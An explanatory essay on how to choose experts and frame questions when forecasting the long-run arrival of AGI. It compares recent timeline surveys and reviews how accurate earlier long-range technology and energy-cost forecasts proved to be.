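# Whom to ask about the long-run future of AI: expert elicitation for distant technologies

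## What expert elicitation is and why the choice of experts matters

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges, from people chosen for their knowledge. Governments, companies and funders use it when a decision depends on something nobody can measure yet, such as the long-run future of AI. A health ministry deciding how many radiologists to train, or a utility deciding whether to build a power station with a forty-year life, has to assume something about AI in 2040 or 2050. Trends in computing power and test scores help a little, but there is no precedent for machines that do most human work, so the data can't settle when they will arrive. Planners therefore ask experts, whose estimates of the date differ by decades.

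Many of the best-known forecast dates come from AI researchers, meaning anyone who publishes research on AI. Most of them do not work on the most capable systems. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reported the dates. Another set comes from a fixed panel that answers new questions every month and includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. The panel's latest dates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation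 80,000 Hours, collects dates from the heads of AI companies and from Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, brought its dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026.

Most of these forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as humans, but each study sets its own threshold.

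| Group | When they answered | What they forecast | Answer | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 | 1,580 researchers | Portfolio |
| Standing panel: experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median year 2050, if it happens before 2100 | AI experts; 264 experts and superforecasters answered both this wave and the first | Forecasting Research Institute |
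| Standing panel: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as above | Median year 2047, on the same condition | Superforecasters on the same panel | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI with four conditions, including robotic abilities | 50% by 2033 | Nearly 2,000 forecasts | 80,000 Hours |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI researcher good enough that a company would drop its human researchers sooner than its AIs | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | The post's six authors | Lifland and colleagues |
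| Company leaders | January 2025 | AGI, without a clear definition | Two to five years away | Heads of AI companies, in public statements | 80,000 Hours |

The rows of the table forecast different things, so the fourth column does not show that one group expects in 2027 what another expects in 2050. An AI company could automate its own research while robots still failed the Metaculus conditions, so 2027 and 2033 are compatible. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the first effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the course of events. Wording alone can change an answer by more than the full range of dates in the table. The AI Impacts respondents who gave 2042 for "every task" gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

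The rows also differ in age, which matters more here than in most fields. In 2016 the AI Impacts respondents put even odds on HLMI at 2061, and the date has come 19 years closer in eight years of surveys. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved even faster. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of the automated researcher before 2029, and by November all six authors thought 2027 likely. Their biggest reason was a report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, recounts METR's finding that Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the historical rate, within one year. Others were less persuaded. Zvi puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data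 on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show far weaker performance on messy real work than the fast forecasts assume. All of them know the evidence but weigh it differently.

Who answers explains less of the disagreement than the table suggests, at least between experts and superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups the same question, their medians were three years apart, and both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. An experiment by Ezra Karger and co-workers also supports this. According to Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public which of three scenarios for AI progress to 2030 was most likely. The groups gave rather similar answers, though the superforecasters leaned towards slower progress, and the large disagreements were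 within each group.

Other divisions look deeper, such as the one between academics and the researchers and engineers who work on the most capable current systems, usually inside companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier laboratories. Professional habit may explain part of this. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", after which researchers had a reputation for promising too much. Company leaders need to raise money, which may make their forecasts more optimistic, but Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scores their forecasts of recent progress as more accurate than most. A planner who consults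 only one of these groups will therefore probably get a biased answer, and it is hard to know in advance how large the bias is.

### How elicitation differs from polls, trends and scenarios

In expert elicitation, an organiser picks people who know about a subject and collects their judgements about something that will turn out one way or another. An opinion poll instead collects what people want or worry about. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a poll in this sense, in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A legislator may well want to know that, but no future event could prove those researchers right or wrong, because they were stating a preference.

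In one study, experts judged risks both inside and outside their own field, and the two sets of answers differed. MIT researchers ran the study as a Delphi, a method in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 272 experts took part in three rounds in late 2025. They rated the severity and likelihood only of risks within their own expertise. Then every expert saw all 24 risks and picked the three areas that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that salience may explain the gap, since the second question invited people to judge risks outside their field.

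Trend extrapolation seems to do without experts altogether. An analyst takes a series of measurements, fits a curve and reads off the date at which the curve crosses some threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, did this with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimated how long the excess over 1 takes to double and ran the curve forward to the level that would mean full automation of coding. If *u* is today's uplift, *u\** the threshold and *T* the doubling time, the wait is

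*T* × log₂[(*u\** − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that uplift is 1.5 today and its excess over 1 doubles every six months. Uplift would then reach a threshold of 9 after four doublings, or two years, and a threshold of 33 after six doublings, or three years. The measurements don't determine the threshold, so someone has to judge where it lies, and also whether the trend will hold. The group had complained of both difficulties with its earlier method, which used METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. An extrapolation therefore depends on expert judgement, often that of two or three people who weren't chosen by any stated procedure. It can also be badly wrong over short periods. The most aggressive version of the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the authors inferred from METR's report three months later.

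A scenario is a detailed story about how events could go. It helps people notice consequences that a date alone doesn't show, but it is easy to mistake for a forecast. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, placed an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI) in 2027. By the time it was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later. They kept 2027 partly because he still considered it the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, advises treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

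### Probabilities, medians and ranges

A forecast such as "AGI by 2050" is of little use without a probability. Experts usually give a distribution over years, which they can summarise in three points. The expert panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The middle date is the median, so the panel considered AGI equally likely to arrive before or after it. The panel also gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive in the 26 years between the outer dates.

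These probabilities are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the chance by 2039 is about 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the published points. These estimates are approximate because the figures are medians across different people, and medians do not multiply exactly. For a ministry planning for 2040, the 20% chance by 2039 is probably the most useful of these numbers, though headlines leave it out.

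A group median also does not show how far the members disagree. Ten experts who all say 2050 have the same median as five who say 2030 and five who say 2070, because 2050 is the midpoint of those two dates. The second group's answers imply that a planner should prepare for two quite different futures.

Organisers can also deliberately add conditions to their questions to learn which evidence would change people's minds. In an exercise that METR (2025) reported, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI development. Their median answers rose to 20.5% and 18% respectively when they supposed that AI systems had outdone human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. Supposing the same for day-long tasks made little difference, since many expected AI to reach that level by 2027 anyway.

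### Calibration, the Brier score and the wait until 2050

Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% probability occur, and likewise for other probabilities. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because an event may fail to happen even if 70% was the right probability.

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The overall score is the average across forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

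The score rewards honesty, which is why forecasting tournaments use it. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives a worse score, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. The score also separates informative forecasters from cautious ones. When half the events happen, a person who always says 50% is calibrated and scores 0.25. A person who sorts the events into 80% and 20% piles and gets the frequencies right is also calibrated, but scores 0.16 on average.

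None of this can be applied to a forecast for 2050 until the outcome is known. The horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, is 24 years, and long-range forecasts (ten years or more) generally share the problem. By the time the forecast can be scored, the decision that depended on it is long past. Even then, one date for AGI is one data point, too few to show calibration. Bold short-range forecasts can be tested sooner. The AI Futures Project will learn by the end of 2027 whether its central claim held, when it will still be too early to check the panel's median.

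Organisers can also ask questions that will be settled sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. This suggests that both groups underestimated progress on this benchmark. It is much weaker evidence about their forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which depend on many things besides the length of coding tasks.

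### Three kinds of competence

The word "expert" covers at least three abilities, and few people have all of them. The first is knowledge of the technology, including what current systems can do, why they fail, and what is about to leave the laboratory. The people who build these systems know the most about this. The second is knowledge of how technologies spread and change societies, which economists, historians and people who run hospitals or factories are more likely to have. The third is skill at forecasting, which means turning scattered evidence into probabilities and revising them by the right amount. 80,000 Hours points out that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field.

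Most planning questions need more than the first kind. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, forecasts capability and adoption separately. It gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It then estimates a "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. The reference case is the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to present in most of them. Adding the two medians gives a rough date of 2044 for AI doing half of those jobs. For an official who cares about employment, the ten-year gap matters as much as the date of the capability. An engineer may have no special insight into that gap, which depends on things like licensing rules, procurement and how fast a hospital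 changes its routines.

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. Those records are evidence of good judgement, and the people who build a technology usually lack such a record. But superforecasters' scores don't show whether their skill carries over to forecasting a technology without close precedent 25 years ahead.

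## How earlier long-range technology forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting technology decades ahead for more than a century, but few researchers have checked the many forecasts whose dates have passed. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found only a handful of studies of the accuracy of technology forecasts, and most of the forecasts in them looked no more than five years ahead. Success rates in the evaluations of longer forecasts range from 14% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from the graders' rules, though some forecasters were probably better than others and some subjects are easier. Readers need to know what each grader counted as a success before they can use these results to judge a forecast for 2050.

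### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known test concerns *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had turned to long-term forecasting, and the book drew on five years of work at his think tank, the Hudson Institute. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports how eight experts from industry and universities independently graded the forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet but might, and a 5 meant that the expert wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright accepted a forecast if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

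Under this rule, a single expert's 3 could make a forecast fail. If the other seven experts gave it a 2, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. It could pass only if one of them had given it a 1 instead. The futurist Andy Hines thought the result looked low and graded the list himself. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close. Both gradings put the strict score a little under half, but a grader who accepted near misses could have reported 74%.

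The forecasts did best in computing and communications, where about 80% came true, compared with less than about half in every other field. The experts gave their best grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence. Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend they could already see. This is plausible, but the computing forecasts may also have been easier. Nobody asked other informed people in 1967 what they expected, and some might have considered widespread business use of computers obvious.

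In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepted Albright's grades and looked at how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of the cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. His evidence is the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the second list was less likely than the first, everything on the first list must have had a probability above 83%.

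On that reading they were very overconfident. If they had given each innovation a 90% chance, then with 45 successes in 100 their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, compared with 0.25 for giving each one 50%. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which they agreed only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a great likelihood, meaning roughly 65% to 90%. Even at the bottom of that range, they should have expected about 59 successes.

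Most of the errors were overestimates of change. According to *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998), the Hudson Institute expected far more change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living than actually came, because it projected the historical pace of change forward. Electronics was the exception, because it changed faster than the historical pace. So although Kahn and Wiener were right about which computing technologies would arrive, someone who relied on past rates of change would have underestimated how far those technologies would advance.

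### How the grading rules change the score

Kott and Perconti got a much higher average score, 0.76 out of 1, for forecasts with a similar horizon. They searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for predictions about military technology in 2020 and found five usable sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, the findings of a US Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. These contained 81 statements they could use, such as a prediction that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army graded only the statements in their own fields, and could give partial credit. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave special consideration to those who knew the field best.

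Several of Kott and Perconti's choices made it easier for a forecast to count as correct. A technology qualified if a finished system had passed its tests, a company offered it for sale, or someone used it even experimentally, in any technologically developed country and at any time up to 2020. They didn't require an army to buy it in quantity, arguing that armies often wait for a war before they adopt a weapon and that the absence of a war shouldn't count against an engineering forecast. Other choices made success harder. They removed caveats, so "possible, if the research succeeds" became a flat prediction. They also published in 2018, so a technology that arrived in 2019 or 2020 could not raise the score.

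The success rate depends on how the grades are counted. The average grade was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81%) scored at least one half, and 59 (73%) scored more than one half. Kott and Perconti also counted the statements that pointed to an area with real progress and active research funding, and by that measure 89% were right. This last figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a technology can attract research money for decades without ever working. It may still interest a research manager who wants to know whether the money went in a sensible direction. Kott and Perconti both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which makes such investments. All the graders were Army employees, and outside graders would have made the result more convincing.

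Scores again differed between fields. The 38 statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Statements about weapons fired at visible targets did worst, at 0.50, partly because the forecasters contradicted each other. One predicted that there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms by 2020, while two others predicted that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft. Two statements about electromagnetic guns conflicted in a similar way. At most one statement in each pair could be entirely true, and the two pairs make up four of the nine statements about weapons fired at visible targets.

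Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a rule that also tests the date. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, they graded about 300 forecasts, each of which gave a year for an event. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of that year. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did.

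The same forecast can be correct under one rule and wrong under the other. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a device would exist in 2020, and engineers demonstrated it in 2008. Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast as correct. Under the 30% rule, the device had to appear within seven and a half years of 2020, between mid-2012 and mid-2027, so it came too early and the forecast fails. Which rule is better depends on the decision. A research funder may be happy to learn that the device was feasible, but a utility that planned its power stations around 2020 would have been unprepared. The date matters a great deal for most planning questions about AI.

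| Evaluation | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | 33 | Average grade of 2 or better from eight experts | About 45% |
| Hines | The same 100 | 33 | Clearly happened by the turn of the century | 49%, or 74% with near misses |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology | 20–30 | Tested, on sale or in trial use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
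| Fye and colleagues | Shorter-range part of about 300 technology forecasts | 1–10 | Happened within 30% of the horizon around the stated year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Longer-range part of the same set | 11 or more | Same as above | 14% |

Scores vary even more when forecasters or their admirers do the grading. A widely repeated claim puts the futurist Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, with 115 of his 147 predictions supposedly correct and another 12 off by only a year or two. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions on the Wikipedia list behind the claim and got 7%. A score is therefore worth little unless someone other than the forecaster graded the predictions by rules that were clear beforehand.

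### Horizon and method

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast, including the maturity of the technology and the type of publication. Only time horizon and method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-horizon forecasts were more accurate than long-horizon ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. The drop to 14% is striking because the 30% rule allows a 20-year forecast to miss by six years, but a five-year forecast by only a year and a half. Fye and colleagues excluded horizons beyond 20 years as outliers, so their results don't cover a forecast made now for 2050.

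The same analysts, at a consultancy called the Tauri Group, then built a larger collection of forecasts for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes it. The analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, and numerical trends did best. Forecasts about computers, robots and autonomous systems were again more accurate than those about other technologies.

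In the study by Fye and colleagues, methods based on asking experts produced the most forecasts of events that actually happened, but quantitative methods predicted the timing more accurately. This makes sense because people who know a field can tell which ideas are feasible and which laboratories are pursuing them, but the date also depends on money, regulation, suppliers and customers. A measured trend already reflects some of these factors because they affected the past data too.

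The trend forecasts may have been more accurate because their subjects were easier, rather than because the method was better. Forecasters use numerical trends for things that people already measure, such as computing speed, and ask experts about things with no data series. None of these retrospective studies could separate the two explanations, because that would require applying both methods to the same questions and, ideally, assigning methods to questions at random.

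Open Philanthropy later paid for a study of long-range forecasts only. Carie Mullins, who had worked on both earlier projects, took forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) found 761 assessable forecasts and could verify 435 of them. She dropped 12 outliers and based her statistics on the other 423. Besides technology, the forecasts covered population, energy, natural resources, the environment and the economy. The economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasts from trend analysis, including qualitative trend analysis, were again more accurate than those from expert opinion.

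She found that events were as likely to come early as late, and that forecasts ten years ahead were no more accurate under the 30% rule than forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead or longer. The rule allows bigger errors at longer horizons, so success rates can stay equal while the dates get steadily worse. If the typical error grew in proportion to the horizon, a ten-year forecast might miss by two and a half years and a 30-year forecast by seven and a half, and both would pass. A 30-year forecast may therefore be less useful than a ten-year one to anyone who needs the answer to within five years.

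An example from her collection shows how lenient the 30% rule can be. In 1972 a forecaster predicted that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was wrong for 2000, but it counts as a success because the rule allows a 28-year forecast to miss by just over eight years. In his review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser criticises the study for treating every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, and advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

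### Energy costs, where experts gave numbers

Surveys about the cost of energy are closer to modern expert elicitation, because the experts give ranges for a quantity that someone will later measure. In 2015 Ryan Wiser and co-workers surveyed 163 wind-energy experts for *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016). The median expert expected costs to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. Five years later the team ran a second survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (2021), and found that costs had fallen far faster than the first group predicted. The second group expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what the first group had expected for that year.

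The wind experts expected too little progress, while most of Kahn and Wiener's errors came from expecting too much. There were many wind experts and they knew the industry well, but averaging over a large panel only removes errors that differ from person to person, not one that most of the panel shares. Repeating the survey after five years revealed that the first forecast for 2030 was going wrong, so an organiser doesn't have to wait until 2030 to learn something about its accuracy.

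Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, made the comparison that the older studies lack. They took six energy technologies for which both elicited forecasts and cost data existed, generated forecasts from simple trend models as they would have looked in earlier years, and compared both sets with the costs observed in 2019. One well-known model of this kind, Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If *c* is today's cost, *r* the percentage fall written as a fraction, and *n* the number of doublings, the future cost is

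*c* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

A hypothetical technology that costs $100 today and gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of production will cost about $51 after three doublings. The formula does not predict how long three doublings will take, so someone still has to judge how fast production will grow.

Overall, the trend models did better than the experts, but both underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, possibly because government policies and growing markets pushed costs down faster than before. Because the comparison used the same questions for both methods, it is better evidence for trend models than the results of Fye and colleagues or Mullins. But it covers only six technologies in one industry, during a period of unusually strong support for clean energy.

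### Why the evidence is thinner than it looks

Muehlhauser reviewed old long-range forecasts to learn how much Open Philanthropy should rely on its own, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. His most basic complaint is that the forecasts are vague. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Another from the same year was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which a machine that does well only on intelligence tests might or might not satisfy. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is clear enough to grade. The energy surveys avoid this problem because cost is a number, although researchers still have to agree on which costs to include.

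A precise forecast can also be impossible to check. One from 1967 predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources to check it against, but one counted people from the age of 15, and the two sources disagreed substantially. Her team verified only 57% of the assessable forecasts. An event that never happened may leave less evidence than one that did, so the unverified forecasts may include a larger share of failures. If they do, the published success rates are too high, by an unknown amount.

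Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and Muehlhauser had to infer Kahn and Wiener's confidence from a sentence and a second list. The forecasters usually gave no ranges either, so the retrospective studies can't measure how often outcomes fell outside them. The wind surveys are better in this respect because the experts gave high and low estimates as well as a median.

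These evaluations also usually lack a baseline, meaning a simple method whose score shows how hard the questions were. A forecaster can get an excellent record by making easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared their forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find the way they modeled guessing convincing. A small study that Kott and Perconti describe allows a rough check. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 scenarios for mental health care over the next 30 years, and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some relevant knowledge. But chance is an easy baseline to beat, and the study did not test whether ordinary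 nurses would have done just as well.

Even a good baseline would leave out the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti point out that their score ignores these, though an army can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one that never arrived. A forecaster who names a few safe developments will score well and may miss the most important change of the period. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) found in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* that factories adopted the internet in the 1990s far more widely than forecasters had expected, and that the integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of expectations.

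The forecasters had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found that many long-range exercises had no plan to check the answers. As far as he could tell, neither the original forecasters nor their funders had ever graded even the most prominent ones. Experts might do better today if they knew that someone would score their forecasts and publish the results, so the old success rates may underestimate what a well-run exercise can achieve. The old rates could also be too high, if only the more careful forecasts were specific enough to grade.

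The evaluations are also less independent than they seem. Albright's and Mullins's studies both include *The Year 2000*, and Mullins took part in three of the projects and reused the 30% rule from the earlier work. Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between separate teams studying separate forecasts.

Meng and colleagues avoid more of these problems than anyone else because they had precise quantities, observed costs, stated uncertainty and two methods to compare. But their results have limited relevance to AGI, which lacks the long cost history and agreed definition that solar panels and wind turbines have. Evidence from energy costs should therefore count for more in forecasting the price of computing than in forecasting the date of AGI.

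### What planners can still learn from it

Separate studies of computing, military technology and energy support using steady, measured trends in long-range forecasts, and the energy study compared trend extrapolation and expert judgment on the same test. But the trend has to be real and its causes have to persist. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and predicted that within ten years they would gain more than a year annually. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. American energy forecasters of 1950 to 1980 had better data, but according to New Space Economy they often underestimated how much more efficiently people would use energy after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. So even if a formula supplies the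 starting point, it is worth asking an expert whether anything is about to break the trend.

Forecasters also tend to be better at saying what will happen than when. An organiser can therefore ask first whether a capability will ever arrive, and then how the chance is spread over the years. The evidence doesn't support any rule for correcting the dates afterwards, such as adding ten years to every forecast. Kahn and Wiener expected too much change in most fields, the wind experts expected too little, and Mullins found early and late errors equally common. Some early predictions about AI were famously too optimistic, but the dates given in recent surveys have moved closer, so adding a fixed delay may correct an error that today's experts don't make.

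Predicting how a technology will affect society seems to be even harder than predicting the technology itself. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. A government that asks when AI will be able to do office work and how that will affect wages should trust the second answer less, even if the same person gives both.

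Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific subject was not related to it at all. Luu came to nearly the opposite view, since the people he found relatively accurate, such as the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subjects deeply. But he chose those people from memory because he already thought they had done well, so they can't show how specialists do in general. Wise's evidence is more systematic, though it is about engineers and inventors of a century ago, and a few companies now hold much of the knowledge about AI. I would put more weight on Wise, but only as a reason to include non-specialists on the panel as well as specialists.

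Finally, experts' ranges are usually too narrow. Kahn and Wiener are the clearest case among long-range forecasters, but overconfidence is also common in easier tasks. Muehlhauser cites a review of laboratory studies in which people who said they were 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions were right only 70% to 80% of the time. Too few 25-year forecasts have been scored to show how large the gap is at that range, but there is little reason to expect it to be smaller. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the expert panel described earlier gave a 50% chance that it comes between 2039 and 2065. If the panel's members are as overconfident as most people, the chance that it comes before 2039 or after 2065 is more than half, and a ministry should have some plan for both.

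## Stating a question that experts can answer and others can check

Whether someone counts as an expert on the future of AI depends on the question. An engineer who trains image-reading systems may know roughly when one will read brain scans as well as a radiologist, but probably not when hospitals will let it work alone. A hospital manager may know the second but probably not the first. If an organiser asks both of them when AI will take over radiology, they will give dates for different events.

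### Capability, deployment and effects

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three targets that forecasters often mix up: capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Capability means that a system can do the work, deployment means that organisations use it for that work, and transformation means that the economy or society has changed as a result. The review attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to differences in definitions and targets. But it also finds that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, so better questions won't remove all the disagreement.

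The researchers and engineers who work on the most capable current systems are the natural people to ask about capability, and other AI researchers can check the claims that fall within their own specialities. For questions about deployment, the organiser needs people who buy, license, insure and supervise the systems. For questions about wages or employment, the organiser needs labour economists and historians, since there is little reason to expect the opinions of people who build AI to be better than anyone else's on unemployment.

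A survey by the AI company Anthropic supports this. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's staff with US adults. By 2030, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was very similar in both groups. The staff therefore seem to differ from other people more in what they expect AI to be able to do than in how they think a given capability would affect employment. The company was surveying its own employees, and a view that both groups share can still be wrong. But a ministry that wants to know about unemployment would probably do better to ask the people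 building AI what it will be able to do, and then give their answers to economists as an assumption.

### How much the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every *task* (HLMI) and others when they will be able to do every *occupation*. It tells both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Portfolio gives those from 2024.

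| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

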